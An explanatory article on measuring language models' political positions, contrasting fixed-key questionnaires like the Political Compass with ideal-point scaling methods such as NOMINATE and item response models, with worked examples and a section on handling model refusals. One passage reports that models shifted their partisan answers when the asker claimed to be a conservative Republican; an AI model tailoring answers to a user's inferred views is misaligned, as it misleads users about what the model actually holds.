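# Measuring the political position of language models with ideal-point scaling

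## Two ways to measure a language model's politics

Ideal-point scaling is a family of statistical methods that place people on a political scale from the pattern of their choices. A person's ideal point is the position, on one or more political dimensions, that best accounts for how they vote or answer questions. Political scientists developed the methods mainly to study votes in the United States Congress, and later extended them to judges, states at the United Nations and ordinary voters. Since 2025, researchers have applied them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving the models bills, court cases and survey questions that people have already voted on, decided or answered.

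Most earlier researchers measured a model's politics by giving it a political questionnaire, often one that people take online out of curiosity. The questionnaires mostly put the models left of centre. Scaling studies give more mixed results, but they often changed the questions as well as improving the statistics, so the difference may not come from the statistics.

### What a program's "political position" can mean

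Measuring a language model's politics does not require deciding whether it can hold convictions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compare 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and define a model's ideology purely by its behaviour. A model's answers to many political questions form a fairly stable pattern, which can be placed in the same space that political scientists use for people. The usual measures of politicians do not depend on knowing their beliefs either, since a senator's vote for a bill is recorded the same way whether it came from conviction or from fear of the next primary.

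This way of thinking is older than language models. O'Hagan and Schein (2023) explain in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* that scholars have proposed hundreds of definitions of "ideology", and that quantitative researchers have mostly avoided the dispute by treating ideology as a scale that predicts behaviour they can count.

The comparison between models and people has limits. People feel some pressure to be consistent, since contradictions are uncomfortable and a public reversal can damage their reputation. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that a model faces no such pressure, and that any consistency it has comes from its training. A model's answers also depend heavily on the instructions that precede the question. In this study the prompts told each model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives, a Supreme Court justice or a voter, and the researchers interpreted the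 results as positions a model expresses in that role. "GPT-5.4 is a moderate" therefore means that GPT-5.4 answers the way a moderate would when given these instructions and these questions. The researchers avoid the phrase "political bias" because a bias is a distance from some correct value, and there is no agreement on what the neutral value is.

### Questionnaire tests

A questionnaire test is a fixed set of political statements with a scoring key that its authors wrote. The best-known example is the Political Compass, a website that the journalist Wayne Brittenden launched in 2000. Respondents must choose strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree for each of its 62 statements on economic and social questions. The test then places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

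The test converts answers to coordinates with a fixed key, which sets in advance how far left or right each answer counts. One of the test's propositions is that globalisation should serve humanity before it serves multinational corporations. A simple key might give −2 on the economic axis for strong agreement, −1 for agreement, +1 for disagreement and +2 for strong disagreement, and then average the scores over all the economic statements. Because the calculation uses nobody else's answers, one respondent can take the test alone and get a score at once. But the zero point then depends on how the statements are worded. If eight people in ten agree that globalisation should serve humanity first, the average person scores left on that statement, and so does a model that merely agrees with the average person.

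Such tests have nearly always placed language models on the left. According to the literature review in *POW* (2025), 14 of 15 political orientation tests put ChatGPT on the left, and a 2024 follow-up found 23 of 24 models left of centre. In *Large Means Left* (2025), every model agreed more with left-leaning parties than with right-leaning ones on Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that matches voters with parties. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the Political Compass and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. All six leaned left on all three, with Compass averages between −1.23 and −0.42 on a scale from −2 to +2. The main exception is Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the survey of earlier work in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026),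 some evaluations place Grok with the left-leaning majority, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight.

A score near the centre of such a test may also come from a model that largely ignored the statements. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) varies the format of the answers so that a model which ignores the content ends up near the origin. The paper again finds the larger chat-trained models mostly in the left-libertarian quarter of the Compass.

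Researchers who use the Compass have a reasonable defence. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that forced choices oversimplify complex views, but argues that the test allows consistent comparison on a large scale and that different tests give similar results. That agreement is some evidence for the Compass, but it would be stronger if the tests were less alike. Most of them ask the model to respond to short, general statements and score the answers with a key, so any fault in that design would affect them all.

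### Roll calls, and who votes with whom

A roll call is a vote in which each legislator's choice is recorded. Parliaments produce thousands of them. Lewis, Poole and colleagues (2026) publish the US Congress's roll calls and the resulting scores on the Voteview website as *Realtime NOMINATE Ideology and Related Data*, and update them as members vote. NOMINATE is the standard family of scaling programs for Congress, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal began in the 1980s.

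The idea behind these programs is easiest to see in a made-up table, with four legislators, four bills and one language model.

| | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Bill 3 | Bill 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | yes | yes | no | no |
| Brown | no | yes | no | no |
| Clark | no | no | no | yes |
| Davis | no | no | yes | yes |
| Language model | no | yes | no | yes |

Adams and Davis never vote alike. Brown agrees with Adams on three bills and with Davis on one, while Clark agrees with Davis on three and with Adams on one. The natural order is therefore Adams, Brown, Clark, Davis. The model agrees three times each with Brown and Clark and twice each with Adams and Davis, so it belongs in the middle. These positions follow from the agreement counts alone, so nobody has to read the bills or decide whether "yes" is the left-wing vote. This works even though "yes" comes from Adams's end of the line on Bills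 1 and 2 and from Davis's end on Bills 3 and 4. The reversed order fits the counts equally well, however, so one has to know something about Adams to tell which end is the left.

Real programs use a probability model instead of counting, because real legislators' votes are less orderly. In *Ideal Point Estimation*, a guide to the literature, Carroll (2023) describes the core assumption that a small number of underlying preferences explains many observed choices. The measurement theory came from psychometrics, the statistics of psychological testing. Carroll traces the congressional work to a 1958 study by Duncan MacRae and describes its spread to courts, campaign donations, Twitter networks and surveys.

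The method can also mislead, because voting records don't distinguish a legislator who rejects her party's bill for not going far enough from one who rejects it for going too far. Lewis and colleagues have published an article on why NOMINATE made Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a prominent left-wing Democrat, look like a moderate as of June 2019.

### Two differences that often get run together

Replacing the Political Compass with a NOMINATE analysis of congressional bills changes both the items (what the respondent answers or votes on) and the scoring. The items become real bills instead of general statements, and the scores are estimated from everyone's answers instead of assigned by the authors' key. Either change can be made without the other, which gives four combinations.

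| | Fixed key or fixed yardstick | Scoring estimated from the answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Written statements or survey questions** | The Political Compass | An election survey, scaled together with its human respondents |
| **Real votes** | Swiss referenda, scored by agreement with each party's recommendation | Bills in Congress, scaled with NOMINATE |

American advocacy groups have long scored real votes against a fixed key. Groups such as Americans for Democratic Action publish scorecards that rate members of Congress on their voting records, and each group decides which votes were right. Studies of language models usually compare the model with a set of parties whose order from left to right is already known.

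In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested what happens when only the items change. Eight leading models answered the 75 policy questions in Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss candidates complete before elections, and 48 federal referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. For each model, Barmettler correlated the parties' order from left to right with the model's agreement with them. On Smartvote the correlation averaged −0.77, meaning the models generally agreed less with parties further to the right. On the referenda it averaged +0.34, and most models agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte.

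So the items seem to matter a lot, though the comparison is imperfect. Smartvote offers four answers and a referendum only two, and two of the eight models voted no on almost everything, which by itself moves a model away from left-wing parties that favour change. Models also do not always land in the centre when they are tested on real votes. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had mostly older and smaller models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary proposals. In all three countries the models agreed most with left-wing parties.

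The scoring method affects the result too, and two of these studies contain evidence of this. Barmettler also built a map of the Swiss parliament from the politicians' own Smartvote answers and placed 66 models on it. By simple agreement, the models were closest to the Social Democrats and the Greens. On the map, which gives most weight to the questions that divide parliament, they were nearest on average to two centre parties, although both methods used the same kind of answers to the same questionnaire.

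Chen and colleagues also scored their votes with a method that combines fixed and estimated elements. They took experts' ratings of each party on an economic and a cultural axis, estimated how to predict those ratings from the parties' votes, and applied the same formula to the models' votes. In the Netherlands, this placed the models in the middle of the cultural axis, near moderate and mildly traditional parties, although by plain agreement they had matched the progressive GroenLinks-PvdA well. The result is good evidence that the choice of scoring method can change a model's position, but weak evidence that the models are culturally moderate, because erratic voting may also place a model near the middle.

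In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) wrote 105 statements and estimated the scoring with an item response model, a statistical model that gives the probability of each answer from the respondent's position and the item's properties. They object that ordinary scoring keys count every statement equally, even though some reveal little. They concluded that off-the-shelf models are less partisan than earlier work suggested. But they also let the models answer freely and counted evasions separately, and ChatGPT 3.5 avoided taking a stance 92.55% of the time. These choices probably explain the milder result more than the weighting does. The study was a pilot with six models, four of which the team had trained to lean one way or the other.

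Aldahoul and colleagues used estimated scoring throughout and varied the items. On 1,221 congressional bills, the models spread over nearly the whole gap between the two parties. On 46 questions from a large election survey, every model fell on the Democratic side. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most conservative on the bills and among the most liberal on the survey. The assigned role, the scaling technique and the people in the comparison also changed, so the difference has several possible causes. Still, estimated scoring on the survey questions produced much the same result as the fixed keys had, which is evidence against the idea that better statistics alone would remove the leftward lean.

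None of these studies put the same models through all four combinations with the same prompts. Barmettler comes closest, with three.

### What a better measure would have to do

Estimated scoring is appealing because no author decides what counts as left. O'Hagan and Schein report the standard reply to researchers who want to "let the data speak", which is that any estimate depends on a simplified statistical model whose assumptions implicitly define ideology. A new measure therefore has to be justified by its performance, and one can reasonably ask four things of it.

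A political score should have a known direction and unit. A Compass score of −1.2 has a direction because the scoring key sets one, but its unit is a point on a questionnaire, which has no fixed relation to how far apart people are politically. An estimated scale has neither a direction nor a unit until researchers anchor it to known actors or items. For the Supreme Court, Aldahoul and colleagues fixed Antonin Scalia on the conservative side and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the liberal side. For individual survey topics, they set the average strong Democrat at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1, which puts the median voter near 0.30.

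The measure should also be reported with its uncertainty. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test built on role-played scenarios, scores models from −100 for conservative to +100 for liberal. Grok's average was slightly conservative, at −7.81, but statistically indistinguishable from zero because its scores varied so much between scenarios, with a standard deviation of about 31.

A stable measurement is harder to get. When Törnberg and Schimmel added one sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of partisan survey questions on which the models answered more like Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. Unlike a senator's recorded votes, a model's answers can change in this way, and an ideal point estimated from them changes too.

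Finally, the score should predict behaviour outside the test that produced it. Barmettler checked whether a model's place on the Smartvote map predicted which side it would favour in the referenda, and found no detectable relation (a correlation of −0.25). With only eight models, the test could have detected only a very strong relation, so the questionnaire may still be of some use in predicting votes. But treating a questionnaire score as a measure of a model's politics in general would require a positive result of this kind.

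## How a table of votes becomes a position

Counting agreements put Adams, Brown, Clark and Davis in order, but it gave no distances between them and treated every bill as equally informative. Scaling programs instead start with an assumed rule for how voters choose, then find the positions that best fit the recorded votes under that rule.

### The spatial voting model

On a single political dimension with the left at the negative end, a voter has an ideal point x. A bill leads to an outcome at y if it passes and at n if it fails, where n is usually the position of existing law. The voter likes an outcome less the further it is from x, and in the standard version this loss grows with the square of the distance. Random noise represents everything else that affects a vote, such as the interests of a large local employer or a misread clause.

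Value of yes = −(x − y)² + noise

Value of no = −(x − n)² + noise

The voter chooses yes when the first value is larger. Subtracting the second line from the first makes the x² terms cancel, which leaves, apart from the noise:

2(y − n)x − (y² − n²) = 2(y − n) × [x − (y + n)/2]

So without noise the vote would depend only on which side of the midpoint, (y + n)/2, the voter stands. Dividing by σ, the size of the noise, gives the probability of a yes:

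P(yes) = F(βx − α), where β = 2(y − n)/σ and α = (y² − n²)/σ

F is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, derived the formula with normally distributed noise, which makes F the cumulative normal curve. A slightly different assumption about the noise gives the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^−z). Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, use the logistic version and report that the choice makes little difference with legislative data.

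The probability of a yes vote is one half at x = α/β = (y + n)/2, which is the item's cutpoint. Suppose a tax cut would move policy from 0.2 to 0.8, and the noise σ is 0.6. Then β is 2, α is 1 and the cutpoint is 0.5. On the logistic curve, a voter at 0.5 votes yes half the time, one at 0.7 about 60% of the time and one at 1.5 about 88% of the time.

The number β is the item's discrimination. Its size shows how sharply the item separates people on either side of the cutpoint, and its sign shows which side is more likely to vote yes. A bill that moves policy to the left has a negative β. The program estimates the sign from the votes.

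However, the votes alone do not show where each outcome lies. A smaller tax cut, from 0.4 to 0.6, with noise of only 0.2 also has a β of 2 and an α of 1, so it would produce the same pattern of votes. A high discrimination may mean that the outcomes were far apart or that little besides ideology affected the vote.

Clinton and colleagues point out that this is the two-parameter item response model long used in educational testing. In testing, x is a pupil's ability, α is called the item's difficulty, and the other item parameter is called its discrimination. Those names don't suit a bill very well, and Gerrish and Blei prefer "popularity" and "polarity". Testing specialists often care most about the questions, because they want to build comparable exams, while political scientists mostly want to estimate people's positions.

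Real legislators sometimes break the assumptions. Under squared loss, a voter to the left of both outcomes prefers the one further left, even if both seem too weak. But in November 2021 all six members of "the Squad", a group of progressive House Democrats, joined conservative Republicans in opposing a bipartisan infrastructure bill because they wanted more progress on a broader programme. Protest votes like these made Ocasio-Cortez look like a moderate in the NOMINATE scores. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025) added an adjustment for each vote, which stays at zero unless the vote fits the legislator's record badly. The adjusted method placed her in the party's progressive wing. This correction assumes that badly fitting votes are tactical, which is plausible for the Squad because its members explained their votes,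 but less safe for a respondent whose motives are unknown.

The model also assumes that votes are independent once the positions are known. Party discipline violates this assumption because it pushes many members to vote the same way. Clinton and colleagues warn that the estimated positions then include the effect of this pressure, which makes the parties look further apart than their members' own preferences are.

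### A worked example with five votes

Suppose five items have cutpoints at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Each item has a logistic discrimination of 2, and yes is always the conservative vote. A language model votes yes on the first two and no on the other three. For now, we treat the cutpoints as known, as if many people had already voted on the same items.

Each position on the line implies a probability for each of the five votes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood, the probability that a voter at that position would cast all five votes this way. The likelihood is 0.11 at −1, 0.21 at 0 and 0.015 at 1. It peaks at 0.24 at a position of about −0.30, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the language model's ideal point.

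When all the items have the same discrimination, the peak is easier to find because it lies where the expected number of yes votes equals the actual number. The actual number here is two, and the third column of the table adds up to 2.00.

| Cutpoint | Vote | Probability of yes at the estimate | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | yes | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| −0.5 | yes | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0 | no | 0.36 | 0.92 |
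| 0.5 | no | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 1 | no | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The estimate is slightly to the left of −0.25, the midpoint between the last yes and the first no. Around that midpoint, the votes on the items at −0.5 and 0 balance each other, as do those at −1 and 0.5. The estimate shifts left because no yes vote balances the no on the item at 1.

With so few items, a single vote can change the estimate substantially. If the language model had also voted yes on the third item, its estimate would have been +0.30 instead of −0.30. When discriminations are equal, the estimate depends only on the number of yes votes, so a more unusual pattern, such as yes on only the last two items, would also have given −0.30.

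### How certain the estimate is

The last column of the table measures how much each item helps to locate the voter. For an item with two possible answers, Newsom (2025) gives the information as the squared slope of the probability curve divided by P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a yes. The slope of the logistic curve is βP(1 − P), so the formula reduces to:

Information = β² × P(1 − P)

*A visual guide to item response theory* (Partchev, 2004) explains that information adds up across items and that the standard error of the estimated position is one divided by the square root of the total. The five items provide a total of 3.33 units of information, so the standard error is 1/√3.33, or about 0.55. A conventional 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to 0.8. The interval is only approximate with so few items, but it covers four of the five cutpoints, so these votes could have come from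 someone well to the left or moderately to the right.

Precision improves slowly because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the information. Reducing it from 0.55 to 0.10 would take about 30 times as many items with the same spread, or 150 in all. Members of Congress vote on many items, and Lewis and Poole (2003) found standard errors between 0.03 and 0.08 on the main dimension for three chambers of Congress, on a scale from −1 to 1, in *Measuring Bias and Uncertainty in Ideal Point Estimates via the Parametric Bootstrap*.

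The location of the cutpoints matters even more. P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so an item is most informative about voters at its cutpoint. With a discrimination of 2, the maximum is one unit. An item with its cutpoint at 3 would add only about 0.005 units for the language model in the example, because a voter near −0.30 would almost certainly vote no. It would take about 180 such items to match one placed at the voter's own position. A higher discrimination wouldn't help, because it raises the information near the cutpoint but makes votes far from it even more predictable.

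The error therefore differs from one respondent to another. For example, bills with cutpoints between the two American parties could locate moderates well but reveal little about how far left the most left-wing respondents are. Classical test theory instead applies a single standard error to every score in a population, a contrast that Dexterities' *test and item information functions in dexter* (2018) cites from the psychologist Susan Embretson.

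The figure of 0.55 is still too optimistic for a real language model. It treats the cutpoints as exactly known and leaves out any change in the answers when someone rewords the prompt.

### Comparison with a fixed key

A fixed key could score the same five votes by averaging +1 for each yes and −1 for each no, which gives −0.2. This is close to −0.30, but changing the items affects the two scores differently.

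If a second questionnaire had every cutpoint one unit further right, at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, a respondent who stayed at −0.30 would vote yes on only 0.63 items on average, and the fixed key would give an expected score of about −0.75. The score would change only because the proposals were more conservative. An item response model takes the new cutpoints into account, so both questionnaires estimate the same position, though the second does so less precisely. Partchev describes this as the method's main attraction, since different people can answer different questions and still get comparable scores. Comparability depends on good estimates of the cutpoints and on a model that describes the respondents reasonably well.

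The logistic model also weights each vote in the estimate in proportion to the item's discrimination, whereas a fixed key gives every item the same weight, or whatever weight its authors chose. Wachter and colleagues object to the weights in ordinary keys.

Estimated discriminations also test whether an item belongs on the scale. In the US House of Representatives of 1999–2000, Clinton and colleagues found that 1,007 of 1,073 roll calls clearly separated members along the main dimension. All but two of the other 66 were lopsided. If people on the left and right agreed equally often with the Political Compass proposition about globalisation serving humanity, its discrimination would be close to zero. The proposition would then hardly affect anyone's estimated position, whereas a fixed key would still add its points.

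Users of fixed keys can run some of these checks, such as correlating each answer with the total score or estimating an overall error. But the checks need answers from many respondents, which scoring with a fixed key doesn't otherwise require. Estimated weights are also limited, because they reflect the people who supplied the answers. A question that sharply divides members of Congress gets a heavy weight on a congressional scale whether or not it matters to anyone else.

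### Estimating positions and cutpoints together

In practice the researcher doesn't know the cutpoints in advance, so the program has to estimate many unknown numbers for both the voters and the items from the same table. Clinton and colleagues count 1,168 for a one-dimensional model of the US Senate of 1997–98, with one for each of 100 senators and two for each of 534 roll calls.

If the positions were known, an ordinary regression would estimate each item's α and β, and if α and β were known, a regression would estimate the positions. Clinton and colleagues' program therefore alternates between the items and the positions many thousands of times, drawing plausible values at each step instead of choosing a single best one. It starts from a prior, which specifies the values that are plausible before anyone looks at the votes. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each position is, including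 the uncertainty that comes from estimating the items.

NOMINATE alternates in a similar way but assumes voters value outcomes differently. Poole, Lewis and colleagues describe W-NOMINATE, a widely used version, in *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*. In this version, the value a voter places on an outcome falls with its distance from the voter along a bell-shaped curve, which is steep at moderate distances and nearly flat far away. A voter far from both outcomes is therefore almost indifferent between them, whereas under squared loss the voter becomes more certain to choose the nearer one as the distance grows.

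Lewis and Poole give the example of a legislator at 1 choosing between outcomes at 1 and −1. The legislator picks the nearer outcome with a probability of about 0.997 under the bell curve and 0.99997 under squared loss, so a vote for the farther outcome is about a hundred times less likely under squared loss. Clinton and Jackman (2009), in *To Simulate or NOMINATE?*, accordingly suggest that NOMINATE, which uses the bell curve, reacts less to the occasional aberrant vote.

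W-NOMINATE also confines everyone to a bounded space. In one dimension the space runs from −1 to 1, with at least one legislator at each end, and in two dimensions it is a circle with a radius of 1. For its standard errors the program uses a parametric bootstrap:

1. It fits the model and calculates the probability of every vote that a legislator actually cast.
2. It creates an artificial table by flipping a weighted coin for each vote, which keeps the vote with that probability and reverses it otherwise.
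3. It estimates all the positions again from the artificial table.
4. It repeats the last two steps many times, 1,000 in Lewis and Poole's description, and measures how much each position varies.

If the model predicts nearly every vote with confidence, the artificial tables resemble the real one and the errors are small. If the model fits poorly, its probabilities are closer to 50% and the errors are larger.

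Principal components analysis needs no theory of voting. Clinton and colleagues' version first adjusts the table by removing each legislator's overall tendency to vote yes and each bill's popularity. It then calculates the correlation between each pair of legislators in what remains, and finds the single set of scores that best summarises those correlations (the first eigenvector of the correlation matrix). The method is fast, and both NOMINATE and the Bayesian programs can use its results as a starting point. But it treats the relationship between position and vote as a straight line instead of an S-shaped curve, so it separates extreme legislators less well. It also doesn't provide standard errors by itself.

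Optimal classification, which Poole (2000) introduced, drops the probabilities and maximizes the number of votes on the correct side of their cutpoints. Checking every possible order of legislators is infeasible, since there are about 1.5 × 10⁶⁴ for only 50 legislators, according to Voteview's *How The Optimal Classification Scaling (OC) Program Works In One Dimension*. The program therefore starts from a sensible order, finds the best cutpoints for it, uses them to improve the order, and repeats the last two steps until the order stops changing.

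In the five-item example, any position between −0.5 and 0 satisfies optimal classification, since it puts all five votes on the correct side. This result is less precise than the probability model's −0.30, but it rests on fewer assumptions, because the extra precision comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. Estimating distances also depends on voters making some mistakes. Poole, Lewis and colleagues warn that W-NOMINATE does badly when every vote fits perfectly, because the votes can then be used to work out the order of the legislators but not how far apart they are. Carroll reports that Rosenthal and Voeten applied optimal classification to the French parliament of 1946–58 for this reason.

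The choice among these methods makes little difference when the table of votes is large. In the House of 1999–2000, NOMINATE and the Bayesian estimates correlated at 0.996. With a small table, the choice can matter a lot. Clinton and Jackman ran W-NOMINATE on 99 important Senate votes from 2007. Fifteen senators ended up at the edge of the scale, which runs from −1 to 1, and the reported standard errors for the most extreme members were around 1. Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, had a position of −0.91 and a standard error of 1.01. Aldahoul and colleagues had plenty of congressional bills but few survey questions, so their survey results probably depend more on the choice of method than their results from bills do.

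### Why zero, direction and unit are conventions

None of these programs can determine the scale's zero point, unit or direction from the votes alone. In the five-item example, multiplying every position and cutpoint by 10 and then adding 50 changes the cutpoints to 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 and moves the language model from −0.30 to 47. If the discrimination also falls from 2 to 0.2, every probability stays the same, so both versions fit the votes equally well. Reversing the signs of all positions, cutpoints and discriminations also leaves the probabilities unchanged, just as Adams and Davis could have swapped ends.

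Researchers have to choose the zero, the unit and the direction of the scale themselves. Clinton and colleagues show that, in one dimension, two restrictions are enough to fix the zero and the unit. Researchers can place two well-known senators at chosen points, such as the liberal Ted Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1, which also sets the direction. Or they can require the positions to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, but then they must still choose which end is which. W-NOMINATE fixes the ends of its scale at −1 and 1, and the user names a legislator who should have a positive score.

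Zero means something different under each convention. Under the first, it is halfway between Kennedy and Helms. Under the second, it is the position of the average legislator in the table. In W-NOMINATE, it is halfway between the two most extreme members. None of these points is the political centre in any wider sense, and the last two can shift when a few members join or leave. A language model's score of 0.0 is therefore not evidence of neutrality unless the choice of anchors gives zero a political meaning.

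The same problem affects comparisons over time. Clinton and colleagues estimated every senator's position before and after James Jeffords left the Republican Party in 2001. They could measure only relative movement, because if the whole Senate had moved right by the same amount, the votes would have looked the same as if all the proposals had moved left. They therefore set the average position to zero in both periods and looked at who had changed places.

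A table that contains only language models can show that one model is to the left of another, but it can't show that all of them are on the left. If they all moved left by the same amount, a scale centred on their average would show no change. Such a scale would therefore hide the shared leftward lean that questionnaire tests report, and detecting it requires including people in the comparison.

### Lopsided votes and extreme respondents

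A unanimous vote contains no information about the voters' relative positions, because every voter is on the same side of its cutpoint. The cutpoint could be just beyond the last voter or a thousand units away, and the likelihood has no finite peak. Nearly unanimous votes have the same problem to a lesser degree.

Programs differ in how many roll calls they keep. By default, W-NOMINATE drops any roll call on which less than 2.5% of voters were on the losing side, along with any legislator who voted fewer than 20 times. In Poole, Lewis and colleagues' example from the Senate of 1967–68, this removes 77 of 596 roll calls. They advise against a much stricter cutoff, such as 10%, because lopsided votes are often the ones that distinguish extremists from moderates. In the House data for 1999–2000, for example, W-NOMINATE used 871 roll calls and Clinton and colleagues used 1,073, and the additional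 votes helped their method spread out the most left-wing Democrats.

A respondent's estimated position can become infinite in the same way. If the language model in the example had voted yes on all five items, every move to the right would have made its votes more probable, so its maximum-likelihood position would be plus infinity. The votes would show only that it probably stands to the right of most of the cutpoints.

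This can happen to moderates too if the cutpoints all lie to one side of their position. On the second questionnaire, with cutpoints from 0 to 2, a respondent at −0.30 would vote no on all five items about 48% of the time. A researcher who saw only those votes could not tell this moderate from a committed left-winger.

Software nearly always prints a finite position for such respondents anyway, but that number comes largely from the program's assumptions. W-NOMINATE places them at the edge of its space, while a Bayesian program relies on its prior, which is what it assumes about positions before seeing any votes. If the prior is a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable position for the respondent with five yes votes is about 1.3. Raising the standard deviation to 2 moves it to about 1.9. The same change moves the original respondent, with two yes votes, only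 from −0.23 to −0.27.

Clinton and Jackman found this pattern in real data when they examined a magazine's claim that Barack Obama had been the most liberal senator of 2007. Obama was campaigning for president that year and cast only 66 of the 99 votes, nearly all on the liberal side. As they loosened their prior assumptions about the bills, his estimated position moved from −1.37 to −1.84, on a scale where the standard deviation among senators was 1. The probability that he was the most liberal senator rose from 0.11 to 0.23, though Bernie Sanders was always more likely to be the most liberal. John McCain had missed even more votes, but his record was less extreme, and his rank hardly changed.

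## Refusals and yes-or-no habits in models' answers

Obama missed 33 of the 99 Senate votes in that analysis, whereas the average senator misses 5–10% of roll calls, according to *Collective contributions to polarized voting* (2025). A chatbot may decline to answer most of a questionnaire, and the form of a question can affect its answers as much as the content does. Scaling programs don't correct for either problem by default, so researchers must handle both when they collect the answers and fill in the table.

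### What counts as an answer

The simplest approach is to force a choice. Aldahoul and colleagues told each model to answer survey questions with one word, "Support" or "Oppose". They also offered "Abstain" for bills and "Neither" for court cases.

An abstain option makes refusals easy to record, but a chatbot's abstention is hard to compare with a politician's. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports that most abstentions in the Parliament come from groups that are in opposition on most proposals, and that models playing members predicted abstentions badly. A chatbot belongs to no coalition, and when it declines to vote on an abortion bill, it probably does so because its training discouraged taking sides on such topics.

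A model can also answer the same question differently on different runs, because it assigns a probability to each possible next word and the program then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Aldahoul and colleagues set it to zero, which nearly always selects the most probable word, and repeated runs agreed almost perfectly. At higher temperatures, researchers can ask a question many times and record the share of yes answers, which distinguishes a model that answers yes in 55 of 100 runs from one that answers yes in all of them. However, 100 runs of one question still count as one item and don't show the model's position on other items.

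Researchers can read the probabilities of the answer words directly if the software gives access to them. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used both these probabilities and ordinary text answers in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, and found the same overall pattern with each.

### Dropping refusals or coding them as the midpoint

Suppose a fixed key scores each left-wing answer as 0 and each right-wing answer as 100, and a model would give 16 left-wing and 4 right-wing answers if it answered all 20 questions. Its average score would then be 20. The table shows what happens when it refuses some of the questions.

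| Questions refused | Left answers | Right answers | Score if refusals are dropped | Score if refusals count as 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 10, from both sides in proportion | 8 | 2 | 20 | 35 |
| 15, from both sides in proportion | 4 | 1 | 20 | 42.5 |
| 10, all of which would have been left-wing | 6 | 4 | 40 | 45 |

Midpoint coding moves a model's score towards 50 in proportion to the share of questions it refuses. A model that refuses three-quarters of them moves three-quarters of the way to 50, so it looks moderate even though its opinions haven't changed. Dropping the refusals avoids this as long as they are unrelated to the answers the model would have given. In the last row they are related, and dropping them also makes the model look moderate when it isn't.

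The same thing happens with an item response model. In the earlier example with five votes, the language model's estimated position was −0.30. If it had refused the fifth item, dropping that item would give −0.25, while counting it as half a yes would give 0.00. Zero is the middle of that questionnaire's cutpoints, so a model that refused all five items and received half a yes for each would also be placed at 0. On the more conservative questionnaire, whose cutpoints ran from 0 to 2, the same model would be placed at 1.

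Barmettler coded missing Smartvote answers as 50, the midpoint, but excluded four models that refused more than 25% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the most, at 83.6%. Barmettler also repeated the analysis with missing answers set to 0, 25, 75 and 100. The remaining models stayed clearly to the left of the average member of parliament every time, so midpoint coding did not create that result. Because of the exclusions, the result applies only to models that are willing to answer.

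The treatment of refusals mattered more on the referenda. When given brief summaries in Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages, Mistral's model refused 42% of the questions and answered yes to 82% of the rest. Counting the refusals as noes would cut the yes rate to about 48%. A model's willingness to answer also varied with the text it was given. Gemini refused 98% of the referenda when given a brief German summary, but only 13% when given the full official text.

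When a model refuses to answer, some researchers ask again. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, a model that declined to judge a dilemma received a standard follow-up asking it to choose an option. This fills in missing answers, but some answers then come from a more insistent prompt than others. Aldahoul and colleagues instead treated refusals as a separate kind of answer when they compared prompts, so a model that stopped answering counted as having changed its behaviour. This mattered most when they asked models to answer "as an LLM" rather than as a voter, because several then refused to take positions.

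### Estimating avoidance before leaning

Wachter and colleagues measured avoidance in its own right. They based their 105 statements on a psychological scale of American conservatism and had eight experts and peers review them. They tested ChatGPT 3.5 and a small Llama model from Meta. They also fine-tuned a liberal and a conservative version of each model by training it further on texts with that outlook. The four fine-tuned versions served as reference points for the scale.

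Each of the six models responded to every statement 105 times in its own words. Another language model then sorted the responses into "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree", "strongly disagree" and "prefer not to answer". The team deliberately left out a neutral category. In studies of people, respondents choose the middle option because they are neutral or unsure, because the statement is ambiguous, or because they don't want to reveal their view, so a middle answer is not the same as a refusal.

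The analysis had two stages. The first used the logistic formula from the previous section, with avoiding the statement in place of voting yes:

P(avoid) = 1/(1 + e^−α(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's tendency to avoid statements, β sets how readily models avoid a particular statement, and α is the statement's discrimination. The statement that government should put economic growth before economic equality had the highest discrimination, so avoiding it was the best sign that a model would avoid others.

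The second stage used only the responses that took a position to estimate where each model stood between left and right. It allowed the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" to differ from the distance between "disagree" and "agree", and allowed these distances to vary from one statement to another.

| Version | ChatGPT 3.5 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.55% avoided | 55.02% avoided |
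| Fine-tuned as liberal | 0.42% avoided | 3.54% avoided |
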